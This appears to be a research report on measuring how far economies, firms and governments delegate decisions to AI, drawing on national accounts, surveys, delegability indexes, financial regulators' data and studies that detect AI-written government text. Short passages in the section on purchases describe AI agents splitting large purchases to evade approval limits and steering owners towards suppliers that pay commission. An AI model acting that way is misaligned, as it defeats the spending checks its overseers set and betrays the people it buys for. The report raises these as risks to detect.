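The result overstates what the laboratories produce because it uses their revenue instead of their value added. GDP counts only the value each company adds to what it buys from others. If the laboratories spend $60 billion on rented computing and other supplies, they add $40 billion, and their share drops to 0.12%. Data-centre operators also add value, some of which might reasonably count as AI. But adding their revenue to the laboratories' revenue would count the laboratories' payments to them twice.

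National borders make measurement harder. When a German company subscribes to an American AI service that runs in America, the sale raises US GDP as an export, although the AI works in a German office. Conversely, much of the investment in the US AI boom went on imported goods, so its net contribution to GDP was smaller than the headline suggests, as Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) points out. If $30 billion of the $50 billion spent on a set of data centres went on foreign chips, $20 billion would be American production.

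However, 0.3% is far too low as a measure of how much production relies on AI. A bank that builds its own model to approve loans sells no AI, and neither does a manufacturer that downloads a free model to plan its deliveries. The benefits appear in the accounts as their profits. Falling prices hide even more of this reliance. If the price of each task drops by 90% and companies give AI five times as many tasks, the laboratories' revenue from those tasks halves.

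An "AI share of GDP" mostly reflects the choice of method. The 0.12% figure is at the low extreme. The highest figure would come from crediting AI with the whole output of every company that uses it, so that a bank with $20 billion of value added would count in full even if it used AI only to edit emails. Statisticians would do better to publish the components without adding them up: the laboratories' value added, AI investment minus imports, and what other companies spend on building and running their own systems. None of these components shows how much an economy depends on AI, but researchers could estimate that by working out how much output would fall if the systems stopped for a month.

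### Purchases that no person looked at

The national accounts have no category for purchases that AI systems make on their own, because they record a purchase of printer ink the same way whoever chose it. Payment records could help identify these purchases if the bank or card company gave each AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) its own credentials. The records would then show what the agent bought, from whom and under what spending limit.

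An auditor could draw a random sample of an agent's payments and ask the account holder how much a person had decided before each one. A person may have chosen the product and left only the checkout to the agent. A person may have set a goal, such as finding a hotel under $200, and let the agent choose. Or the agent may have decided on its own that something needed buying. The agent makes no choice in the first case, has some choice in the second, and has the most in the third.

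The share of spending that passes through people also depends on whether we count orders or dollars. Suppose a company's agent places 1,000 orders in a month. It makes 900 of them alone, at an average of $50, and sends 100 larger ones, averaging $4,050, to a manager who examines them. By number of orders, 90% of the agent's purchasing is unsupervised, but by value it's 10%, or $45,000 out of $450,000. If the company lets the agent spend up to $300,000 a month alone, the agent is authorized to spend more than six times what it currently does without supervision. If the company raised that limit, the change would show that it trusted the agent more, even before the agent's spending rose.

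Agents may also evade approval limits by splitting large purchases into small ones. If orders above $500 need approval and the records contain an unusual cluster at $490, someone should check for this.

Much automatic spending is older than AI agents. Households have long paid bills by standing order, and Kulveit and colleagues note that algorithms already handle some trading, logistics and product recommendations. A useful data series would separate spending under fixed, human-written rules, such as reordering when stock falls below fifty boxes, from spending that a system chooses for itself. It would also leave out financial trading, because an algorithm can trade billions of dollars in a day without buying anything that anyone consumes.

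Even an accurate figure for unsupervised spending would not show whose wishes the agent was following. An agent that buys exactly what its owner would have bought has only taken over a chore, but one that steers its owner towards suppliers who pay commission has taken some of the owner's influence. A company could test this by changing an instruction, such as telling the agent to avoid a certain supplier, and seeing how quickly the purchases change.

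### Can output boom while control weakens?

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check widens over time. In their theoretical model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result stays high because checking takes human time and experience. They use the term "Runaway Risk Zone" for work that is cheap to automate but too expensive for people to check.

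Competition pushes companies into that zone anyway. Suppose an agent can write a safety report for $1, customers pay $100 for it, and an expert's check costs $60. The company makes $99 on an unchecked report and $39 on a checked one. If one in twenty unchecked reports contains an error that costs other people $3,000, the average harm is $150, and each unchecked report leaves society $51 worse off on average. The company still earns more by skipping the check, and its sales are the same either way. Spending to repair the damage may raise GDP further.

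Catalini and colleagues expect the supply of people who can check AI's work well to shrink at the same time. Companies that automate beginners' work stop training the experts they will need later, and senior staff help create the data used to train the AI that replaces them. AI systems may share the same blind spots, so using them to check each other is risky, even if it is tempting. Catalini and colleagues warn that without large investments in verification, the result would be a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output is enormous but serves people less and less.

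The argument's weak point is its assumption that bad output keeps selling. Customers stop paying for software that crashes, and insurers charge more for companies whose products hurt people. Checking work can also take much less effort than doing it, as with a crossword. The model is most convincing where mistakes take years to surface or harm someone other than the buyer, as with the safety reports.

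One strong quarter of US growth doesn't confirm the theory. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), and output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose at its fastest pace since 2020. But productivity was 2.4% higher than a year earlier, only slightly above the long-run average of 2.2%. The paper predicted in February that AI would transform the global economy within 12 to 24 months, and the productivity figures don't yet show this. Faster growth wouldn't settle the matter either, because output would also boom in what Catalini and colleagues call an "Augmented Economy", in which people scale up their checking along with the machines.

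The accounts are even less informative about government, because statisticians generally value public services at what they cost to provide. If the benefits office starts wrongly refusing a tenth of its claims, its measured output stays the same as long as its running costs do. Its measured output may even fall if it automates well and halves its costs.

Pay data could distinguish between two theories of how AI will affect income. Catalini and colleagues expect income to move towards people who can verify AI's work and take responsibility for it, so experienced checkers should earn more relative to everyone else while companies hire fewer beginners. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, predicts that labour's share of income will keep falling towards zero, so checkers' pay would eventually fall too.

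## How much do businesses let AI systems decide?

National accounts don't record who made a decision, so researchers have to ask executives or employees. In 2026, the share of businesses using AI was a quarter in one large survey and nearly nine in ten in another. Neither figure measures how much those businesses let AI decide, but the reasons for the gap suggest which questions a better survey should include.

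### A quarter of businesses, or nearly all of them

The US Census Bureau's biweekly survey asks whether a business used AI "in any of its business functions" in the last two weeks. In the latest results, 25.0% said yes, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Lichtenberg adds that "another 28.2%" expect to use it within six months, but that figure almost certainly includes current users. In the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 17% to 20% of businesses were using AI and 20% to 23% expected to be.

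The wording of the question strongly affects the reported rate. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", which a manufacturer might take to exclude a chatbot in the marketing department. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) found that the reported rate among manufacturers rose from about 5% to 12% when the Bureau broadened the question. The Bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026, because an executive order had renamed AI "Super Intelligence". The new question, quoted in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026), also gives more examples, such as forecasting and pricing. The 25.0% probably comes from this version, so the new wording could explain some of the recent growth.

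The polling company Gallup asks workers how often they use AI in their role, with answers ranging from "daily" to "never" (The Common Sense, *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work*, 2026). The most quoted result in Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is that 53% use it at least a few times a year. This would include someone who asked a chatbot for help with three emails in a year.

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly nine in ten participants in a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey said their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one business function. Of the participants who use AI in their own jobs, 44% were top executives.

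| Survey | Who answers | What they are asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, late 2026 | US businesses of all sizes; 200,000 receive each round, and about 20,000 answered in late 2025 | Did the business use AI in any function in the last two weeks? | 25% |
| Gallup, August 2026 | Random sample of US employees; 23,717 took part in February, according to Kemp (2026), in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* | How often do you use AI in your role? | 16% daily, 32% at least a few times a week, 53% at least a few times a year |
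| McKinsey, May to June 2026 | 1,719 people in 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* | Does your organisation regularly use AI in at least one function? | Nearly 90% |
| Atlanta Fed, November 2025 | 1,032 US business executives | Which of seven kinds of AI does your firm use? | 78%, weighted by employment |

Part of the gap arises because some figures count businesses and others count workers. If 99 shops with ten workers each don't use AI and one company with 1,000 workers does, only 1% of businesses use AI, but about half of all workers are employed by a business that does. Gallup confuses the two when it describes the 49% of employees who say their organisation has integrated AI as "49% of U.S. organizations".

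Census Bureau data suggest that differences in who was sampled are not the main reason the Atlanta Fed's rate was 78% when the Census rate was 18%, although Allen thinks they probably are. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a longer set of AI questions that about 117,000 businesses answered between November 2025 and February 2026. Weighting by employment raised the share using AI from 18% to 32%, which closes 14 points of the 60-point gap. Even among businesses with 250 or more employees, only 40.7% reported using AI in Willison's average of the Census results up to October 2026.

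Most of the gap must therefore come from the questions and the people who answered them. The Atlanta Fed's list includes robotics and machine learning for data processing, so it reminds executives of older tools they might not think of as AI. Executives may also feel pressure to say they are using AI, as Allen points out. Only about 10% of businesses replied to the longer Census survey, so the Census rate could be too high or too low if AI users were more or less likely to reply.

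Payment records avoid some of these problems. By September 2026, more than half of businesses were paying for AI, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). But the data come from Ramp, a corporate card company whose customers may buy more software than the average business. Payment records also miss free tools and AI built into other software. EIG (2026), an American research organisation, warns that workers may use built-in AI without knowing it.

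A business can also count as an AI user while using AI very little. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 American adults and found that 9% of workers accounted for more than half of all the hours that workers said AI saved them. If delegation is similarly concentrated, a national average will hide the few teams where AI does most of the work.

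### From helping with a task to taking it over

The longer Census survey comes closer to measuring delegation because it covers what happened to workers' tasks. Of the businesses using AI, 66% used it only to help workers with tasks they already did. The other 34% used it to replace tasks, create new ones, or both. Since 18% of businesses used AI at all, at most about 6% of US businesses were replacing tasks with it. Of those, 71% had replaced only a small number, so fewer than 2% of all US businesses had replaced more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also found that only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of AI.

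These figures are nearly a year old, and replacing a task is different from handing over a decision. A clinic that uses AI to transcribe recordings has replaced a task without handing over any important decision. A lender whose staff approve loans based on AI summaries, like the officials in the benefits office, would say AI only helps them.

McKinsey surveys organisations about AI agents, which it defines as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. Among organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40% say they are scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. The rates within any one function are much lower, at 12% in IT and 3% in manufacturing. "Scaling" means a company has gone beyond a pilot, but the agents might need approval for every step or for none.

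Case studies can show more of what changes inside a company. An April 2026 report by MIT's Working Group on Generative AI and the Work of the Future covers more than 20 companies. In the AI applications the group examined, supervising automated systems made up more of people's work and operating processes by hand made up less. The group found no consistent change in the skills required. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes the study as showing employees "moving into supervisory roles", which suggests a broader change than the group found. A sample this small can't show how common the shift is, and more time spent supervising could mean either closer control or a longer queue of things to approve.

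### What agents could do

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *The Delegation Divide*, ask how much work people could hand over to agents, whether or not anyone has. Their Agent Delegability Index starts from O\*NET, a US government database that breaks occupations down into tasks. Two AI models rated all 18,796 tasks on four levels, following rules that the researchers had fixed in advance:

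- **No meaningful role:** an agent can't do any substantial part of the task or speed it up much.
- **Augmentation:** a person does the task with AI's help at each step.
- **Partial delegation:** an agent can do substantial parts alone, but a person has to do at least one essential step or correct the result.
- **Full delegation:** given a goal and access, an agent can finish the task to the standard of a competent worker. A person only assigns the task and accepts the result.

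The ratings are based on the agents publicly available in October 2026, without robot bodies. After weighting the tasks by employment in 146 countries, the researchers estimate that 35.2% of the world's task time is at least partly delegable and 2.5% is fully delegable. The at least partly delegable share is higher in high-income countries (48.7%) than in low-income ones (22.5%), mainly because more people in poorer countries do physical work. Full delegation is most common for tasks that take a person about twelve minutes.

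The index counts a partly delegable task in full, so the 35.2% is not the share of working hours that agents could take over. Suppose a job consists of four equally weighted tasks, and an agent could do half the work in two of them and none in the others. The index would score the job at 50%, although the agent could take over only a quarter of the work. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño calculate a separate measure of delegable working time, which is better suited to questions about hours.

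The 2.5% also partly reflects legal requirements. Raters are supposed to judge what is technically feasible, regardless of the law, but the index's example of a task that falls short of full delegation is a radiology report, which a licensed radiologist has to sign. If a country dropped that requirement, the task might move up a level without any improvement in the technology. The index separately records whether the obstacle is physical presence, legal accountability, personal trust or access to systems. For monitoring human influence, the tasks held back only by legal accountability matter most, because a legislature could remove that obstacle quickly.

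Older indexes measured exposure, meaning how much AI could speed up or assist a task. In the best-known one, a task counts as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. Exposure and delegability can differ in principle. A model might help a radiologist write a report much faster without being able to take over the job. An agent with access to a company's accounts could reconcile them with its bank statements, a task that a chatbot could barely help with.

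Across occupations, however, the new index has a correlation of 0.93 with that exposure score, so the two share 86% of their variation (the correlation squared). This is above the limit of 0.80 that the researchers had set in advance, and they accept that their index doesn't rank occupations in a new way. It also provides the levels, the obstacles and the coverage of countries outside the United States, which the exposure score lacks.

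The ratings seem fairly consistent. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two models' ratings agreed at 0.77, and a blind human rating of 300 tasks agreed with the models' consensus at 0.85. But these scores measure agreement about descriptions of tasks, and nobody gave the 18,796 tasks to agents to see which ones they could finish.

### What people hand to Claude

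Data on actual use can partly check such ratings. The AI company Anthropic publishes an Economic Index based on samples of conversations with its model, Claude. Software matches each conversation to an O\*NET task and classifies how the person and Claude share the work, so Anthropic can report patterns without staff reading the conversations.

Two patterns count as automation. In one, the user gives an instruction and takes the result with little further exchange. In the other, the user mostly passes information back to Claude, such as a program's error messages, until the task is done. Three patterns count as assistance, which Anthropic calls augmentation: the user refines work with Claude, asks it to explain something, or has it check work the user has already done.

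In the September 2025 release, about half of the conversations in Anthropic's chat app counted as automation. For businesses that connected Claude to their own software, the share was 77%. The difference makes sense, since a company that builds a model into its software usually wants a result rather than a conversation. Figures from a chat app therefore probably understate how much businesses delegate.

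The classification covers only the conversation, not how people use the output. Someone who asks for a complete letter and then rewrites every paragraph before sending it counts as automating the task. A manager who discusses a redundancy plan with Claude for an hour and then follows all of its advice counts as being assisted, although Claude had far more influence over the outcome.

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño find a correlation of 0.69 between delegability and observed use across occupations, so the two share about half of their variation. Prices, regulation, habit and some workers' preference for Claude would account for some of the rest. Across 101 countries the correlation is 0.86. Countries where agents could do more of the work use Claude more, but they are mostly richer countries, where people can more easily afford it.

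### Finance: counting uses and suppliers

Financial regulators have come closest to asking businesses directly about delegation. In November 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey in which British financial firms reported how automated each of their AI uses was. Some 55% of uses involved at least some automated decision-making. In about a quarter of those, the system made a range of decisions itself but was designed to involve people in critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous. The survey predates the current generation of agents, so these shares may well be higher now.

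The 2% is a share of uses, which can be very different from a share of decisions. Suppose a bank has 50 uses for AI, and only one, a system that blocks suspicious card payments, is fully autonomous. If that system screens 10 million payments a month and the other 49 uses contribute to 200,000 decisions between them, it accounts for 2% of the bank's AI uses but makes 98% of its AI-assisted decisions. The bank could report both numbers, along with the amount of money at stake, with little extra work because its systems already count transactions.

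In the same survey, outside companies supplied a third of the AI uses, up from 17% in 2022, and the three most common suppliers of AI models accounted for 44% of those that firms named. Nearly half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. A bank that relies on a supplier's model it only partly understands may keep full legal authority over its lending while the supplier decides when and how the model changes.

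The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, published a report on monitoring banks' dependence on AI suppliers in October 2025. Its indicators cover how critical a service is to a bank, how concentrated the suppliers are, and how easily the bank could replace its supplier. The report found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring and that a lack of common definitions made their data hard to compare.

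Concentration among AI vendors is easy to underestimate when several of them rely on the same supplier. A standard measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, adds up the squares of the market shares, so a single supplier gives 1 and ten equal suppliers give 0.1. Suppose ten banks buy loan software from five vendors, with two banks each. The index for vendors is 5 × 0.2² = 0.2. If four of those vendors build on the same AI model and the fifth uses another, the index for models is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. An update to the shared model could change lending at eight banks at once, and a regulator who had listed only the vendors wouldn't expect it.

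### Loans and job applications

Some lenders publish the share of their loans that are fully automated. Upstart, an American lending platform, reported throughout 2025 that its share was more than 90%. For a personal loan, this means that nobody at Upstart was involved between the request for a rate and the payment of the money. Because the figure counts finished decisions, it is much closer to a measure of delegation than a survey of AI use is. However, it leaves out the limits that the banks lending through Upstart set on the loans they will accept.

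When a person signs off on a decision, the AI system's influence depends on how much that person relies on its output. In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. Under that ruling, a company can't avoid the rules on automated decisions just by having an employee pass on the result.

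A researcher could test how strongly a lender relies on a score by comparing applicants just above and just below a threshold. The two groups have nearly the same finances, so a careful human reviewer should treat them similarly. If staff approve 25% of applicants just below the threshold and 90% of those just above it, the score determines most decisions in that range.

In hiring, AI can have its largest effect before a recruiter sees any applications. Workday, which sells recruitment software, told a US court in a discrimination case that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its tools over the period in dispute. That figure doesn't separate rejections by people from rejections by algorithms. Employers' records of who got the job wouldn't reveal the software's influence either, since a person usually makes the final choice. An employer could find out more by adding a few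 randomly chosen low-ranked applications, unmarked, to the ones recruiters read. If recruiters invite those applicants to interview about as often as the others, the ranking has been excluding people the recruiters would have wanted to meet.

### Questions that would measure delegated authority

A survey could ask about all this fairly cheaply if it dropped the general question about AI use and picked one kind of decision, such as approving a loan or rejecting a job applicant. The best person to answer is whoever runs that process, since a chief executive may not know the details. For a fixed month, the questions might be:

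1. How many of these decisions did your organisation make, and in how many did AI recommend a result or narrow the options?
2. How many took effect before any person had looked at the case?
3. When a person did look, how often did they see the original documents, and how often only material that AI had prepared?
4. How many of the AI system's recommendations did people change?
5. What is the largest sum the system can commit without approval, and has that limit changed in the past year?
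6. Who can change the rules the system follows, and how long did the last change take?
7. If the system stopped working tomorrow, how many of these decisions could your staff make next week?

Suppose a lender handled 8,000 applications in the month, all with an AI recommendation. It decided 5,600 without human review, 1,800 after an employee read an AI summary, and 600 after an employee read the full file. In the Census survey, this lender would simply answer "yes". Its answers here show that it made 70% of its decisions without a person, 22.5% with an employee who relied on AI for the facts, and 7.5% with an employee who could check the facts.

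Many managers won't know the answers. In late 2025, 10% to 11% of businesses answered "do not know" to the much simpler Census question, so the survey needs that option too, and a rise in its use would itself be informative. Researchers could ask a small random group of firms to pull the figures from their system logs and compare them with the managers' answers. The wording should also stay the same from year to year. When it has to change, researchers could give the old version to a random half of the sample and the new version to the other half, to measure how much of any jump comes from the new wording.

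## How far has AI entered government decisions?

Governments disclose more about their use of AI than most businesses do. Some publish lists of their AI systems, officials answer surveys, and governments release enough text for researchers to search for signs of AI writing. All of this evidence suggests that AI use in government is growing, but very little of it shows how many decisions AI determines.

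### What the official lists contain

The US inventory of federal AI use cases for 2025, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) released in April 2026, has 3,611 entries from 56 agencies. About half, 1,818, describe AI that agencies have deployed or piloted, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). An entry might describe a small experiment or a system that handles thousands of cases a day.

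The growth rate of reported federal AI uses is uncertain. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a one-year rise of 105% from 1,757 uses in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69%, apparently from the 2,133 uses in ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the growth probably came from both better reporting and new uses, "and also NASA." According to FedScoop, NASA's entries rose by about 2,260% to 425, which implies only about 18 the year before. NASA therefore accounts for more than a quarter of the total increase from 2,133.

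The most widely used tools may not appear in agencies' AI inventories. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify that they use ordinary commercial AI products without listing each use, unless the use is "high-impact". An agency where every official drafts letters with a chatbot could therefore not list it. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

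The high-impact label, given to 445 uses, comes closest to measuring AI influence. It applies when AI output is "the principal basis" for an outcome. The 2024 inventory used a broader test, covering AI that would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found 32 that agencies had downgraded. In more than half of those cases, the agency's reason was that AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision.

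The downgraded uses include machine learning that sorts threats at FBI field offices. An agent presumably still decides what to do about each threat, but the software affects which ones the agent sees first. Moon and Boudreaux would call this agenda control, and a test of what the final decision was based on will miss it. The test could also miss AI's influence on a benefits official who reads an AI summary and signs, because the agency can say that the official's judgement is the principal basis for the decision.

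Agencies have to describe testing, monitoring and appeals for their high-impact AI uses, but the entries for more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lack some required information. In FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*, Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that the Justice Department's entries make it extremely difficult to tell who does the oversight.

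The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard has a test closer to the older American one. It covers tools that "significantly influence decisions or interact with the public", as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). Each record sets out a tool's purpose, how it works and how it affects decisions, so a reader should be able to learn the official's intended role. There were 59 records in May 2025, and Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* now counts 136 from 73 public bodies. Central government has to publish records, but other public bodies are only encouraged to. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also lets public bodies withhold information that might endanger safety, hinder law enforcement, harm commercial interests or help people game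 the system.

The Dutch register is broader still, because it covers algorithms of all kinds. One entry describes a simple decision tree that helps the health inspectorate choose which new care providers to look at first. Including such simple tools seems sensible, since they can affect people as much as sophisticated models can, but it makes the total a poor measure of AI use. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) counted about 1,450 descriptions on 5 June 2026, of which only 41 concerned high-risk AI systems, 653 concerned "impactful" algorithms and 757 concerned others.

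The Dutch total grew by 40% in eleven months, partly because organisations were still catching up on paperwork. According to the Dutch government, the tax authority had 84 impactful algorithms in mid-2025 and had dealt with 39 of them. Amsterdam has published 69 algorithm descriptions and Maastricht none, probably more because Maastricht is behind on its paperwork than because it has no algorithms.

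An entry in any of these lists can describe how officials are meant to use a system, but not what they do when they disagree with it. To show that, each entry would need yearly counts like those a good business survey would collect.

### What countries and officials report

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, found in its *Digital Government Outlook 2026* that 35 of 36 countries reported using AI in at least one area of government. That count has almost no room to rise, and a country can qualify with a single system, so the breakdown by type of use is more useful. Thirty-one countries use AI for internal processes, 27 for public services and 13 for policymaking.

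The trend in policymaking is unclear. The number of countries that reported using AI for it rose from 11 (of 33) to 13 in two years, but Greece, Slovakia and Switzerland joined the data in that time and could account for the whole increase. They can't account for all of the increase in internal processes, from 23 countries to 31. The answers cover 2023 and 2024, and neither the United States nor Germany took part, so the Outlook can't show how far AI has spread in government by late 2026.

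Fifteen countries used generative AI to write reports or summaries that inform decisions, and 13 used it to help draft policy documents. The OECD considers these uses mostly lower-risk and the approach cautious. In the benefits office, however, a summary kept an applicant's own account from reaching the official.

Brazil's Alice system, one of the OECD's examples, shows how much AI can influence government decisions without making them. It checks public purchases for signs of fraud and error. In 2023 it analysed nearly 191,000 purchases and triggered 203 audits, or about one for every 940 purchases. Human auditors still judge the contracts they examine, but they may never see a type of fraud that Alice doesn't flag. They might have found even less without Alice, though. Auditing a small random sample of the purchases it didn't flag would show what it misses.

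The OECD also asked about safeguards, which relate more closely to human feedback than adoption does. Only 11 of the 36 countries audit AI systems after deploying them, and only 8 give citizens a way to comment or complain. An earlier OECD review of 200 government uses of AI found that AI spreads faster where data are available and procedures are standardised. If that is right, routine decisions about individuals, such as benefit claims, are more likely to move to AI early than policy decisions. But because the review is a collection of examples, it can't show how common each kind of use is.

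Surveys of officials provide more direct evidence about daily work. In the Center for Data Innovation's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index* (2026), over 70% of the 3,335 public servants surveyed in ten countries said they use AI. The sample averages about 330 people per country, so a national figure near 70% would have a margin of error of about five points even if respondents were chosen at random.

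Google, which sells AI to governments, sponsored the index. Its questions suit a company selling AI, though the sponsorship doesn't make the answers wrong. The index scores countries on enthusiasm, empowerment, enablement, embedding and education, and treats higher scores as better on all five. A ministry whose staff happily accept whatever the AI recommends could score very well. "Embedding", the measure of how far AI is part of everyday work, would be a useful warning sign if the survey also asked whether officials could still do the work without AI.

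### Estimating how much of a text AI wrote

Official documents offer evidence of AI use that doesn't depend on what people report. One method treats a collection of documents as a mixture of human and AI writing and estimates the proportions. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) applied this method to United Nations press releases, among other texts. The researchers used releases from 2019, before ChatGPT, as their sample of human writing. They produced AI samples by having a language model compress human texts and expand them again.

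They could then compare how often words occur in each sample. If AI wrote a fraction α of the sentences in a new collection, a word should appear in this share of them:

observed share = α × AI share + (1 − α) × human share

Solving for α gives:

α = (observed share − human share) ÷ (AI share − human share)

Suppose "crucial" appears in 2% of human sentences and 10% of AI sentences, and a ministry's latest press releases use it in 3.2% of sentences. Then α, the estimated share of sentences written by AI, is (3.2 − 2) ÷ (10 − 2), or 15%. Another word might give 11% or 20%, so researchers use many words and choose the α that best fits all of them.

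The result describes the whole collection and can't identify which releases AI wrote. It would be 15% whether AI wrote every sentence in 15 out of 100 releases or 15% of the sentences in each of them. The method also assumes that people still write as they used to. If officials have picked up "crucial" from reading AI text and now use it in 2.8% of their own sentences, the true share is 0.4 ÷ 7.2, or about 6%. *How does congressmember use AI*, which tracked such words in speeches to the US Congress, acknowledges that their growing frequency doesn't prove a rise in AI use.

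*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports an AI share of about 14% for international organisations and 24% for company press releases, but those figures are now old. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimates that 89% of biomedical papers at the end of 2025 involved AI-assisted writing, but that the share of paragraphs was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections. An estimate for a government would depend just as much on whether researchers counted documents or paragraphs.

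### What the newest studies found

Most recent studies of official text use a classifier, a program that judges each document or passage separately. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, trained one on old parliamentary texts and on versions that AI wrote from summaries of them. They tested it on texts from 2021 and early 2022, when almost nobody in parliament could have been using AI, so they could count anything it flagged as a false alarm.

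Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran about 3,000 US and Chinese government documents through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Decker, in *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, used the same detector on the Congressional Record and bills. Pew Research Center used a version of it on web pages.

| Documents | What the study counted | Latest result | Before ChatGPT | Source |
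|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK written statements, January to April 2026 | Texts that look AI-written as a whole | 2.1% | 0.1% | Suvanto and colleagues |
| The same UK statements | Texts with at least one AI-written paragraph | 15.5% | 2.4% | Suvanto and colleagues |
| Swedish parliamentary motions, 2025–26 session | Texts that look AI-written as a whole | 6.5% | 0.03% | Suvanto and colleagues |
| The same Swedish motions | Texts with at least one AI-written paragraph | 9.4% | 1.0% | Suvanto and colleagues |
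| Floor speeches in the US Congress | Largely AI-written speeches | 3% | Not given | Decker |
| Written remarks that members of Congress add to the record | Largely AI-written remarks | 26% | Not given | Decker |
| Four US government sources, early 2026 | Average AI-written share of a document | 5% | Near zero | Atkinson and O'Bryan |
| Six Chinese government and party sources, early 2026 | Average AI-written share of a document | 7% | Near zero | Atkinson and O'Bryan |
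| Web pages on .gov sites, 2026 | Pages with significant signs of AI writing or editing | 0.8% | 0.4% | Pew Research Center |

False alarms alone can't explain the rise in the UK, because subtracting the 2021 rate still leaves about 13% of statements with an AI-written paragraph. Suvanto and colleagues also searched the texts for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "language model" and found no disclosures of AI use.

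In the United States, AI writing is most common in the least consequential texts, such as the written remarks that members of Congress add to the record, which are often congratulations and tributes. Among the US sources that Atkinson and O'Bryan studied, an army journal had the highest score, at 10%. They found no sign of AI in documents about AI from the Federal Register, the government's official journal of rules and notices. But they had only 86 such documents from 2026, so AI could still have written about 3% of all such documents. They also checked only the first 50,000 characters of long documents.

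Atkinson and O'Bryan found that AI writing in China was concentrated closer to policymaking. The internet regulator scored 13%, but that sample mixes binding rules with news and commentary, so the AI text may not be in the rules. Pangram helped fund their study and gave Decker free use of its detector. Independent evaluations rate the detector highly, but testing the same documents with a competing detector would be more reassuring.

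### Who chose the policy?

Whether AI worded a policy is a separate question from whether AI determined it. If a minister decides to cut the time allowed for appeals from 30 days to 14 and has AI write the announcement, a detector will flag nearly all of the text, although a person made the decision. If an adviser asks AI to choose between twelve options and then defends its choice in their own words, the detector will flag nothing.

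Decker tried to measure the effect on policy by having Claude rate the ideology of speeches and bills. AI-written texts in the Congressional Record were more socially progressive, by 30% of the gap between the parties. The effect in bills was smaller and seemed to come from resolutions, with no change in substantive legislation. Decker concludes that there is so far no need to worry about AI influencing legislation. This goes too far, because an ideology score would hardly change if AI altered a definition, deadline or exemption, and a busy staff member might leave those details to AI.

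AI can influence legislation before anyone drafts a bill. One congressional subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the questions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). The suggestions could affect what lawmakers hear, and AI-text detectors wouldn't find them in the final law. House guidance forbids using AI to finalise legislation, but most of the staff interviewed said they didn't know the rules, and nobody could name a case where they had been enforced.

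In December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 US Department of Transportation employees that Google's Gemini model could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations, ProPublica reported the following month. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. A staff member briefed on the matter said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished.

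People clearly set the overall policy here, which was to issue more rules faster. But a transport rule also contains many smaller choices, such as how often a company has to inspect a pipeline or which vehicles are exempt. Someone who only proofreads a finished draft may not notice choices that they would have had to make if they had written the rule themselves. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers, which left fewer people who could write the rules without AI.

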